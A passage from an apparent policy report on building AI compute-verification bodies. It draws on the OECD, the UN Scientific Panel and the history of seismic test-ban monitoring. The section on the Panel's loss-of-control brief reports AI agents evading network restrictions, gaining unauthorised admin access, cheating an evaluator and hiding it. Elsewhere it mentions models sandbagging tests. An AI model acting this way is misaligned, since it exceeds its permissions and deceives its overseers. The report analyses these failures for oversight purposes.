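A hosted body can have different members from its host, as the FATF does. But under the 1957 treaty, a country outside the parent organisation could join the security control only if every member of that organisation agreed. An AI body would need the FATF's arrangement, in which its own members decide who joins, because under the 1957 rule any of the OECD's 38 members could keep China out.

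Membership is only part of the objection. China joined the FATF after other governments had written its standards, and had a strong commercial reason to accept them. An agreement to cap the largest training runs would need China from the start, and Chinese officials would expect to help write the rules. FATF reviewers mostly deal with laws, banks and their supervisors, whereas AI inspectors might handle code that a government guards as a military secret. Even with an equal vote, China might object if an organisation it could not join employed the inspectors and supplied their offices and computers.

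The founders could reduce this problem by hiring Chinese staff and giving the new body its own computers and budget. But the more they separated it from the OECD, the less they would gain from having a host. The OECD would still provide payroll, meeting rooms and legal services. These are worth having in the first few months, but several other organisations could supply them.

### What peer review teaches an inspector

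Peer reviewers learn some of what inspectors need. They question officials, compare a government's claims with its records, and defend their findings when the government objects. If several countries agreed to keep registers of AI chips, reviewers could ask whether the law required every owner to register, how many sites the regulator had visited, and what it did about missing chips. They might discover that a country had no law allowing anyone into a private data centre. Finding such gaps would help with legal authority, one of the four things a verification body needs on its first day.

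But the reviewers would mainly be checking the regulator, and reviewing laws gives no practice in finding hidden chips. If a government hid 50,000 chips in an unregistered building, its regulator's files could still be in perfect order, and the reviewers could find nothing wrong.

The OECD would be more useful for designing the declarations. Developers often repeat calculations during training, so two honest companies could report figures 50 per cent apart for identical runs if only one counted the repetitions. The OECD could give several companies the same description of an imaginary data centre, ask each to fill in a draft form, and rewrite any questions they answered differently.

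After that, it could ask volunteers for confidential figures from real sites and send engineers to check a sample. It would have to borrow the engineers, perhaps from the AI institutes, and set up a secure way to handle the forms. Willing companies might be harder to find. Bogen and colleagues warn that firms may resist reports that are easier to compare, because these could expose gaps in their practices. Researchers at the University of Tokyo also met objections when they suggested scoring the Hiroshima reports.

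## Could a United Nations scientific panel prepare the ground?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has American and Chinese members and reports to every UN member state, so it avoids the membership problem of the Network and the OECD. Its forty members assess other people's research, but they do not test models as the institutes do or visit sites as IAEA inspectors do. The Panel could at most prepare for a verification body by helping governments agree on what they want to limit and how well anyone can check it.

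### What the founding resolution allows

The Panel's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025). The resolution asks the Panel to analyse "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and to publish an annual summary report, plus thematic briefs on subjects the Panel chooses. The findings must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel could therefore report that inspectors cannot yet tell reliably what a data centre's chips are computing, but it could not urge governments to fund better sensors or sign a treaty.

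Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Their two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created.

The resolution does not authorise the Panel to run experiments, commission technical trials or enter a company's premises, and no company has to answer the Panel's questions. The words "existing research" seem to rule out original trials. A Panel member could still run a trial at a university, and the Panel could assess the results once they were published. The resolution also has no rules for handling confidential material, and a company would want to see such rules before it showed anyone code or job logs.

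The Assembly limited the Panel to non-military AI, which is a serious restriction for work on verification because the two-state cap would apply equally to military and commercial training runs. The Panel could assess methods for inspecting commercial data centres, and many of those methods would work equally well at military ones. But it could not consider how to inspect a military site without exposing its secrets, which may be the hardest part of the negotiations.

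The resolution provides no new budget. It asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whose help it could not have done its work. The report also names 21 people who supported the Panel as coordinators, fundraisers, communications staff, editors and rapporteurs from other UN bodies, but no technical testing team.

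### The vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the Panel without a vote, according to its record. It appointed the members by vote in February 2026, and the United States objected.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended the panel's forty members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The American representative told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She warned that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies, and complained that the selection was not transparent.

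The complaint about transparency is partly justified. The resolution required an open call with published criteria and made candidates disclose conflicts of interest, but it did not require Guterres to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. The warning about authoritarian influence is weaker, because a few members might get a sentence softened but could hardly dictate the findings. The resolution allows at most two members of any nationality. The United States and China each have two, and Russia and Iran have one each. All the members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the first report represents a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full.

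American officials objected to ceding authority to a panel that only reviews research and cannot inspect anyone. They would probably object much more strongly to giving it inspectors.

### The first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, presented the findings remotely, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments discussed AI at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. The Network took longer, twenty months, to agree on its first guidance document, but its members were negotiating rules for their own work, while the Panel was summarising research.

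The report ranges from farming and jobs to deepfakes and child safety. Its most direct finding on verification is that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but set those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or external verification. Companies also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the data that companies choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that society largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that their models are safe.

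Under a capability ban, a treaty inspector would rely on the same company tests to judge whether a state was complying. The report lists several reasons to distrust these tests. A model may have memorised the answers, recognise that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose. Researchers can look for dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access.

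The report also says that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and operating environment. Inspectors could use a matching hash to prove that a company was using the approved model, but the same model might be able to do much more after the company connected it to new software. A capability ban would have to specify which tools inspectors should include in their tests.

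The most useful figures for a compute cap show where computing power is located. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. An inspectorate that worked only in the United States and China could cover 90 per cent of this computing power. These figures exclude undiscovered clusters, which an inspectorate would also need to find.

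The Panel thinks AI developers, governments and scientists need to talk more regularly. It describes the existing forums, including the Network and the OECD's partnership on AI, as partial and ad hoc, and suggests a permanent UN platform as one promising option. The Panel proposes this platform for dialogue, which could include discussion of inspection methods.

### The brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The brief describes how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. About 1,200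 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

The Panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This was a good use of its mandate, and the brief came out quickly. But the Panel had no power to demand OpenAI's records. Without the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, the Panel would have had little "existing research" to assess.

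In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that people lose control of an AI system that acts by itself when they can no longer reliably steer, restrict or stop it. Bengio said that three conditions had come together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

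The brief reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any. In its press release, the Panel draws lessons on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The brief also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good reason to share reports internationally. But an incident report usually depends on a company noticing a problem and admitting it, while verification also has to work when a government would rather hide the problem.

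The incident also matters to inspectors because workload verification relies heavily on the operator's logs. The agents gained administrator access without authorisation, according to dpa-AFX, and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as saying that monitoring was one of several layers that failed. An honest operator could therefore unknowingly give inspectors an inaccurate log if an AI system had concealed its actions. Inspectors would need records that agents could not alter, and the treaty would need a way to distinguish a government that cheated from one that did not know what its AI systems were doing.

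The Panel's website lists only two publications, the July report and this brief. The subjects the Panel has named for future briefs include the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The last could easily cover verification. dpa-AFX reported that Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, but this invitation gave the Panel no right to information.

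### The Scientific Advisory Board's case for compute

The Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN Secretary-General and is separate from the Panel, has already addressed verification directly. In June 2025, more than a year before the Panel's first report, it published a six-page brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. The Board's briefs represent its members' views rather than the UN's.

According to the Board, nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model, but states could verify other things now or soon, such as how much compute a developer has, where the chips are and whether the developer followed agreed safety tests. The Board gives five reasons for concentrating on compute, all of which face some difficulty under the two-state cap.

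| Compute is | The Board's argument | Difficulty under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Frontier training needs huge computing power, and the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade | Better algorithms could produce the same capability with fewer operations |
| Detectable | Large clusters need a lot of physical equipment, unlike data and algorithms | From outside, a data centre is hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings |
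| Excludable | Governments can withhold chips, but people can easily copy data and algorithms | States that control the chips gain power over those that don't, and some already use export controls |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and connections | These show what the chips could do, not what they did |
| Concentrated | Few companies can build frontier AI, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | A small number of suppliers does not help inspectors find chips already sold |

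The case for compute is still strong, because the alternatives are worse. But the first argument is also a reason why a cap would need regular revision. Doubling every six months produces about a millionfold increase in ten years. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used a tenth of the permitted operations would reach the cap in about 20 months.

The Board's most practical suggestion is compute-based reporting. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body. The compute supplier would confirm this notification before giving the developer access to the chips. Governments could later turn this into a licensing system in which only certified developers could use large amounts of compute. The Board considers the approach technically feasible but does not address the politics.

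This check would work best when the developer rents its chips from somebody else. A developer with its own data centres would be checking its own notification, and so would a government that trained models itself. Developers could also divide a run between suppliers. If three suppliers in different countries each provided 4 × 10^26 operations, none would see a violation, but the run would exceed the cap by 20 per cent. The international body would have to add up the reports and would need a way to tell that the three jobs belonged to one model.

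The Board also considers verification built into hardware, which could confirm facts about a training run without showing inspectors the developer's secrets. The most optimistic experts it consulted thought such a system could be in production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The Board expects that sophisticated features inside the chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. It suggests starting in the meantime with self-reporting and cryptographically protected audit trails, which an operator could not easily change afterwards.

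For the most sensitive work, the Board suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. These resemble the jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues describe. Baker took part in the roundtable that informed the brief, as did Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager, so the brief adds little independent support to the estimates in their reports. It does show that the UN can bring together most of the leading specialists in AI verification without asking governments for a new mandate.

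The Panel could take this work further in a thematic brief. The July report discusses the concentration of chips and computing power mainly as a source of market power, political risk and inequality, whereas the Board treats it as an opportunity for verification. The Panel could consider both views together, include the sensor measurements that researchers have published since June 2025, and assess which of the Board's suggestions have held up. Because the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, its conclusions would probably carry more weight with governments than the Board's.

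### A UN unit that tests models

Accascina wants the UN to have its own technical staff, starting with a small permanent evaluation unit. Governments could authorise the unit as part of UN80, the UN's current reform programme, and build it from existing assets such as the International Computing Centre. AI companies would let the unit test their models on the same voluntary terms they already accept from the British and American institutes.

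He thinks the companies would gain a safety credential credible beyond London and Washington. He also worries that a single government can now decide who gets access to an important model. In his account, the United States blocked Anthropic's most capable model under export controls, then released it two weeks later to about a hundred American institutions, and other countries had no say in either decision.

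A UN unit would give those countries a source of information independent of the American government. A team like one of the more established national institutes would cost about $10 million a year at 2024 levels. That is affordable, but the Panel's reliance on donors suggests governments would have to be persuaded to pay.

Like the Network, though, the unit would be a weak predecessor because it could test only the models that companies chose to provide. The risk of leaks would also give companies a reason to refuse. Accascina acknowledges that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but argues that nuclear safeguards looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. However, the IAEA got its powers from a treaty, whereas his unit would depend on voluntary agreements that a company could end.

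### Would shared findings make a treaty easier?

A panel that reviews research does not train inspectors. When a treaty took effect, the panel's forty members could not go to a data centre and count chips, and their reports would not give anyone else the right to do so. The usual reply is that governments must agree on the facts before they can agree on limits. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that shared scientific understanding had been a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, although it did not guarantee cooperation.

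This reply is fairly convincing for AI, because it is so hard to define what should be limited. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^27 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^26 to train a model and another 4 × 10^26 to have a second model write its training data. The developer is 20 per cent below the cap if only the training counts, but 20 per cent above it if writing the data counts too. Two governments could sign the same text with different interpretations in mind, then accuse each other of bad faith. A scientific panel could point out the ambiguity and explain what each definition would miss.

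The Panel could also report how reliable each inspection method is. If researchers had found that a power sensor missed one hidden training run in ten, negotiators could decide whether to accept that error rate or add other checks. The Panel would have to find suitable published tests, but this work would be within its mandate.

The Panel's definitions so far are too general for inspectors to use. If a treaty banned systems that humans cannot "reliably" control, one inspector might accept a system that obeyed 999 commands in 1,000 and another might reject it. Negotiators would still have to choose a test and a passing score. These choices depend partly on how much risk governments will accept, and the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate leaves such decisions to governments.

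Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write the UN's reports, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They expected participation to make governments more willing to act on the findings. They also wanted a separate group of scientists to write a faster annual report on the most advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining political legitimacy.

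The Assembly chose something close to what they had warned against, with independent scientists writing the reports and governments commenting afterwards. The July report does cover many subjects in little depth, but the September brief examined one serious risk in detail and appeared within months, whereas an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. The Assembly's choice looks reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, even though governments can more easily ignore findings they had no part in writing.

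At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres also called for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within that time, backed by independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, so his successor would have to pursue it.

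The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Dialogue's co-chairs will then consult governments on priorities for international AI governance. A brief on verification published before May would give them something specific to discuss.

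Technical trials would probably have to wait longer. The seismic experts who worked on a nuclear test ban ran trials, so a scientific group can do more than review papers. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks if member states set them, and the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027. Until then, institutes or universities could test methods in volunteers' data centres and publish the results for the Panel to assess.

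## Has scientific work before a treaty produced working verification?

The closest precedent for incubation is the Group of Scientific Experts (the Group), the seismic experts who ran trials for a nuclear test ban. Governments created it in 1976, twenty years before they adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Group designed a worldwide system for detecting underground explosions, tested it three times, and passed on much of the design, software and expertise to the organisation that now runs the treaty's monitoring. It also had an earlier failure to learn from, since other experts had studied the same problem in 1958 and governments still could not agree to ban underground tests five years later.

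### The 1958 experts and the 1963 treaty

A nuclear explosion in the air or the sea is fairly easy to detect from its sound and radioactive debris. If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the only sign at a distance may be seismic waves, vibrations in the Earth that earthquakes also produce. Anyone monitoring a test ban has to detect these waves, locate their source and decide whether it was an earthquake or a bomb.

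On 1 July 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the British proposed a network of about 170 control posts, each with around ten seismic sensors. The network would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a five-kiloton explosion (the energy of 5,000 tons of conventional explosive). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these unexplained events a year, and American experts expected about 100.

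Further research soon made the problem look harder. In 1959, scientists described how a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Corden, in a 2013 article on the test ban, recounts that the United States then insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on-site inspections of suspicious events. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

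The 1958 estimates support his view. If there were 100 unexplained events a year, seven inspections would cover 7 per cent of them and three would cover 3 per cent. Even on the Soviet estimate of 20, seven inspections would cover about a third. Both governments were therefore prepared to leave most of these events uninspected, and were arguing over how many inspections would deter cheating.

The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed with Britain later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and it had no verification system. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain the omission of underground tests differently from Daley. They say the science needed to verify a ban on them did not yet exist. Both explanations are probably right, because the state of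 seismology determined how many events would remain unexplained, and governments decided that they could not accept that number on the terms available.

### A group with no treaty to serve

Research continued after 1963, mostly in national programmes. The United States had spent about $450 million on seismic detection by 1970 and placed 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. Experts still met occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting there in July 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group of experts with a clear political mandate.

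Sweden proposed the Group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, agreed to create it. The Conference asked the Group to specify an international system consisting of a network of seismic stations, links for sending their data quickly, and centres for analysing the data. The Group had no authority to negotiate a treaty or accuse anyone of breaking one.

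Governments chose the Group's scientists. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, attended at least one of the first four sessions. According to Console's list, Romania was the only member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at the first session, but the others soon joined. China is not on the list, though its experts were taking part by March 1986. The Group therefore started useful work before all the important countries had joined, and its open membership let the rest join later.

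Between the formal sessions, members wrote technical papers, and Frode Ringdal, the scientific secretary, combined them into reports. The first full report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty observatories. Each would routinely send a short summary of every signal it detected, with details such as its arrival time and strength. Full recordings contained far more data than the communication lines of the time could easily carry, so an observatory would send them only when somebody asked about a particular event. An AI inspectorate could similarly collect routine summaries from every data centre and request detailed logs only when something looked wrong.

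VERTIC, a London organisation that researches verification, writes in *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) that there was little political support for a comprehensive ban when the Group began. VERTIC thinks the Group helped keep the idea of a ban alive, and that the Group's research was unconnected to political negotiations.

The separation was only partial. In the Group's March 1986 report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations called its work "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others said that the requirements of a treaty were outside its responsibilities. The Group also adopted its main reports by consensus, which took time. By March 1986, more than a year after its first large test ended, members had agreed on only a provisional summary of the results.

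### Three tests

The Group held its first worldwide test from 15 October to 14 December 1984 to find out whether countries could exchange the short summaries over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. Experimental data centres then combined the summaries into lists of seismic events. The weather network carried the data intact in many parts of the world, and most of the Group's procedures worked, although some needed more development. The Group then redesigned the system to make much greater use of full recordings, and in 1987 it agreed to test the new design.

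The main phase of the second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. Thirty-four countries sent data from 60 stations for 42 days to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. More than 100 people worked at the national data centres that prepared the material. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Group said that much of the system had worked well, but it also listed a good many failures:

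- About 20 per cent of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and analysts could not match more than half of the signals to any event.
- All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. They were meant to produce much the same results.
- The final bulletins usually came out a day or two later than planned, and a few were at least fifteen days late.
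- About half the stations were in and around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few stations.

The disagreement between the centres resembles the one among American, British and Singaporean evaluators, who got different scores when they tested the same AI model. The seismologists had been working together for fifteen years when the centres disagreed, but they had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a signal, which they described as crucial for governments checking compliance. They had concentrated on detecting and locating events, which was difficult but much less likely to start a political argument.

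The third test began in January 1995. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and more than 50 countries eventually took part. A single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, replaced the four earlier ones, so there were no longer separate results to reconcile. It ran continuously until February 2000, and its reviewed bulletins covered 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day. It started with seismic data and later added data from instruments that detect sound in the ocean, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material.

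By then, governments were negotiating the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where talks ran from 1994 to 1996. The largest test began in 1995, during these talks, and continued for more than three years after governments signed the treaty. Only the 1984 and 1991 tests were clearly incubation. The 1995 test was closer to the work of a preparatory commission, and it probably attracted more countries because they could see a use for the results.

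### What the treaty took over

The treaty's monitoring system follows the outline of the 1978 report, with stations around the world sending data to an international centre. The prototype centre in Arlington transferred its software to the permanent one in Vienna in stages, finishing early in 2002. The prototype centre had also trained analysts and engineers, many of whom later supported the new system. Several members of the Group joined the treaty organisation's staff or advised its verification working group.

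The treaty uses four monitoring technologies. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring to be the most developed of them, largely because of the Group. The comparison is useful evidence because the other three technologies had to be ready for the same treaty. However, Ringdal had been the Group's secretary throughout its existence. Seismology had also received a great deal of national research money before 1976, so the Group can claim only part of the credit.

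The monitoring system works. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, according to Ringdal and colleagues, and analysts quickly reported them to the treaty's signatories. But the Group's preparation did not make the system cheap or quick to install. The treaty organisation (CTBTO) certified its first station in 2000 and had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities by late 2021. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.1 billion, of which roughly 80 per cent went to verification (CTBTO 2025).

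On-site inspections are much less advanced than the sensors. They become available only when the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, and that had not happened by 2025. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), a report from a conference of verification specialists, says that scientists found inspections harder to separate from politics than the sensors. An AI agreement would probably depend more on inspections than the test ban does, so the Group succeeded at the easier part of what such an agreement would need.

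The treaty also leaves each government to decide whether an event was a violation, using data from the organisation in Vienna. Countries therefore need their own experts. In Norway, the seismic research institute NORSAR advises the government and provides details that the Vienna staff are not allowed to give. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a small country without chip specialists would have to rely on another government's interpretation of the logs.

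### Why it worked, and what an AI group would lack

Dahlman chaired the Group from 1983 until it finished its work in 1996. According to VERTIC's summary of his lessons, scientists can do useful preparation even when governments have not committed to negotiate. He thinks the link to the Conference on Disarmament mattered because it gave governments a formal reason to send experts and pay for stations and tests. A long mandate kept the work going, and many of the experts later helped implement the treaty. According to the 2018 conference report, the Group had only two chairs in twenty years and did much of its work between meetings.

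These lessons are plausible, but they come mainly from people who took part. Dahlman, Ringdal and Console all belonged to the Group, and nobody can know what would have happened in the 1990s without it. Ringdal and his co-authors say that negotiators took advantage of a window of political opportunity. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The Group's work meant that negotiators had a tested design when the opportunity came, though it did not create the opportunity.

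An AI group could copy the mandate and the stable leadership fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding a forum. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity and cannot commit their governments' data centres to a trial. The Network's members are government bodies, but they do not include China. The Soviet bloc's slow start and China's late arrival suggest that an AI group could begin without everyone, as long as the absent countries could join later on equal terms. The Network is not in a good position to offer those terms, because one of its members describes it as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

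Data would be an even bigger problem. The Group tested its system mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal no military secrets. Seismic records also have civilian uses, and earthquake agencies used the bulletins from the third test to improve their own. Few companies would share the logs of a frontier training run as freely. An AI group could start with the nearest equivalent to an earthquake, such as the training of a small open model in a university data centre. But a developer might disguise a forbidden run, so the group would also need trials in which one team hid such a run and the others tried to find it.

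Seismic waves also cross borders. The United States paid for a huge array of seismometers in Norway because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests. After an underground test in Nevada in September 1957, American officials announced that it had not been detected more than 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the officials corrected the figure to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the test. Independent stations made it hard for officials to maintain a mistaken or convenient claim. Nobody can detect an AI training run from another country in this way, so an AI group would need the monitored country's cooperation much earlier.

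Finally, the 1978 design survived because the Earth, and therefore the problem, hardly changed in twenty years, even though communications advanced from telex messages in the 1970s to 36 gigabytes a day now. AI changes much faster than the Earth does, so an AI group would have to keep revising its methods, especially those that distinguish training from other work.

### Preparing to verify nuclear disarmament

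Diplomats have tried to repeat the Group's success for nuclear disarmament, though no disarmament treaty is expected soon. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted 175 to none to set up a group of governmental experts on how to verify disarmament. That group met only three times, in 2018 and 2019. Meanwhile, VERTIC consulted officials and researchers about creating a standing scientific group like the one on seismic monitoring.

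Experts would have to consider how to check warheads, nuclear material, equipment and whole factories, which is a much broader subject than seismology. A careless inspection could also teach other countries how to build a bomb. AI verification similarly involves many kinds of objects and secrets to protect. Participants at the 2018 conference blamed an overloaded mandate for the failed attempt to create verification for the ban on biological weapons. They also stressed that negotiators need the resources to rehearse inspections and correct what goes wrong. An AI group would probably do better to start with a narrow task, such as counting chips at a declared site, than with every possible limit on AI.

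By mid-2025, governments were still discussing whether to create the standing group. VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* (July 2025) reports that Brazil and Norway were promoting the idea, and that the General Assembly had asked for three informal meetings on it. Participants discussed a panel of about 25 experts serving in a personal capacity. This might protect the experts' independence, but it would give up an advantage Dahlman emphasised, that governments sent the experts and then paid for the tests. More than eight years after the 2016 vote, the proposal had broad support in principle but had produced only consultations and no joint trials of its own.

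### Daley's warning for AI

Daley applies the test-ban history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise.

Daley expects the usual problems of verification to make one another worse. A government that fears spying will limit what inspectors can see. The limits leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds a hidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing reserves from the same data. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

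The seismic record partly supports him. Better sensors did not prevent the test-ban treaty, and probably helped it, but seismometers reveal little about a country except what shook the ground, and sensors in a data centre would reveal more. His point about opponents is stronger. Decoupling was a real technique, but opponents of a ban could assume it was easy and treat any chance of cheating as disqualifying. In 1999, three years after the Group finished its work, the US Senate rejected the treaty. Senators' concerns included whether it could be verified and whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Corden also notes that the standard for "effective" verification has come to require detecting smaller and smaller explosions.

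An AI group could at least make the choice clearer before negotiations start. Under the two-state cap, 50,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months to reach the limit. If trials showed that inspectors could reliably find a cluster of that size within a year, governments would have about seven months to respond. They might still disagree about whether seven months was enough, but they would be arguing about a tested figure. Daley wants independent teams to repeat such tests and state how uncertain the results are. He also wants the inspected country to be able to check what information the monitors collected and kept.

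He calls the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within an established system of arms control. He suggests shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The Group's main trial in 1991 took only seven weeks, but after agreeing to hold it, members spent four years acquiring equipment, writing instructions and running smaller tests. An unofficial AI group could skip the diplomatic approvals, but it would still have to do that preparation and find a government or company to lend it a data centre.

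## How fast have new inspection bodies been built when governments wanted them?

The seismic experts had twenty years to prepare, but other inspectorates have had only months or even days. In July 1988, American inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union less than seven months after the two countries signed the treaty allowing inspections, and the agency that sent them was created after the signing. In 1991, inspectors from a new United Nations commission were in Iraq about two months after the Security Council ordered the country to disarm. In 2013, the first inspection in Syria took place nine days after the decision to hold it.

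This record is the best argument for building an AI verification body only when governments want one. Waiting can also prevent waste. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter from an official history, the United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the 1987 treaty. An inspectorate founded at the time of the first proposal would have had almost nothing to do until then. By the end of 1987, officials knew which missiles the treaty banned, where they were and how many inspections it allowed, so they could tell whom to recruit and how to train them. Anyone planning an AI inspectorate today has to guess whether it will count chips, test models or do both.

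### From decision to first inspection

In the table, "decision" means the signing of the treaty or the adoption of the resolution that called for inspections.

| Body | Decision | Formal founding | First inspection | Time from decision to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US On-Site Inspection Agency | 8 December 1987 | 26 January 1988 | 1 July 1988 | 206 days |
| UN Special Commission in Iraq | 3 April 1991 | 19 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 days |
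| Joint chemical weapons mission in Syria | 27 September 2013 | 16 October 2013 | 6 October 2013 | 9 days |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | After 29 April 1997 | More than four years |

The On-Site Inspection Agency carried out American inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate about 2,700 missiles. A military task force began planning a week before the signing. The agency's first 40 or so staff arrived on 8 February 1988, and from mid-April to early June they rehearsed at 31 American missile facilities in the United States and Europe, according to the chronology republished by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty took effect on 1 June and allowed inspections to start 30 days later. American teams carried out 133 inspections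 in the first 60 days of the inspection period. The United States had carried out one inspection the year before, under an agreement that let 35 states check one another's military exercises.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles after the Gulf War. The Security Council approved the plan for the Commission on 19 April 1991, and Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, became its chairman. By 14 May, Iraq had agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any record and interview staff. The first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June, according to the UN chronology. At that point, the Commission's headquarters had at most about a dozen officers and experts.

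The Syrian mission was faster still. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The Security Council and the executive council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, approved the operation on 27 September. Four days later, 19 OPCW staff and 16 UN staff arrived in Damascus. On 6 October they made their first verification visit, and Syrian workers began cutting up warheads and bombs, as the UN's *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reports. The letter proposed a mission of about 100 people. The UN and the OPCW formally established it on 16 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mandate and Timelines*, ten days after inspectors had begun work.

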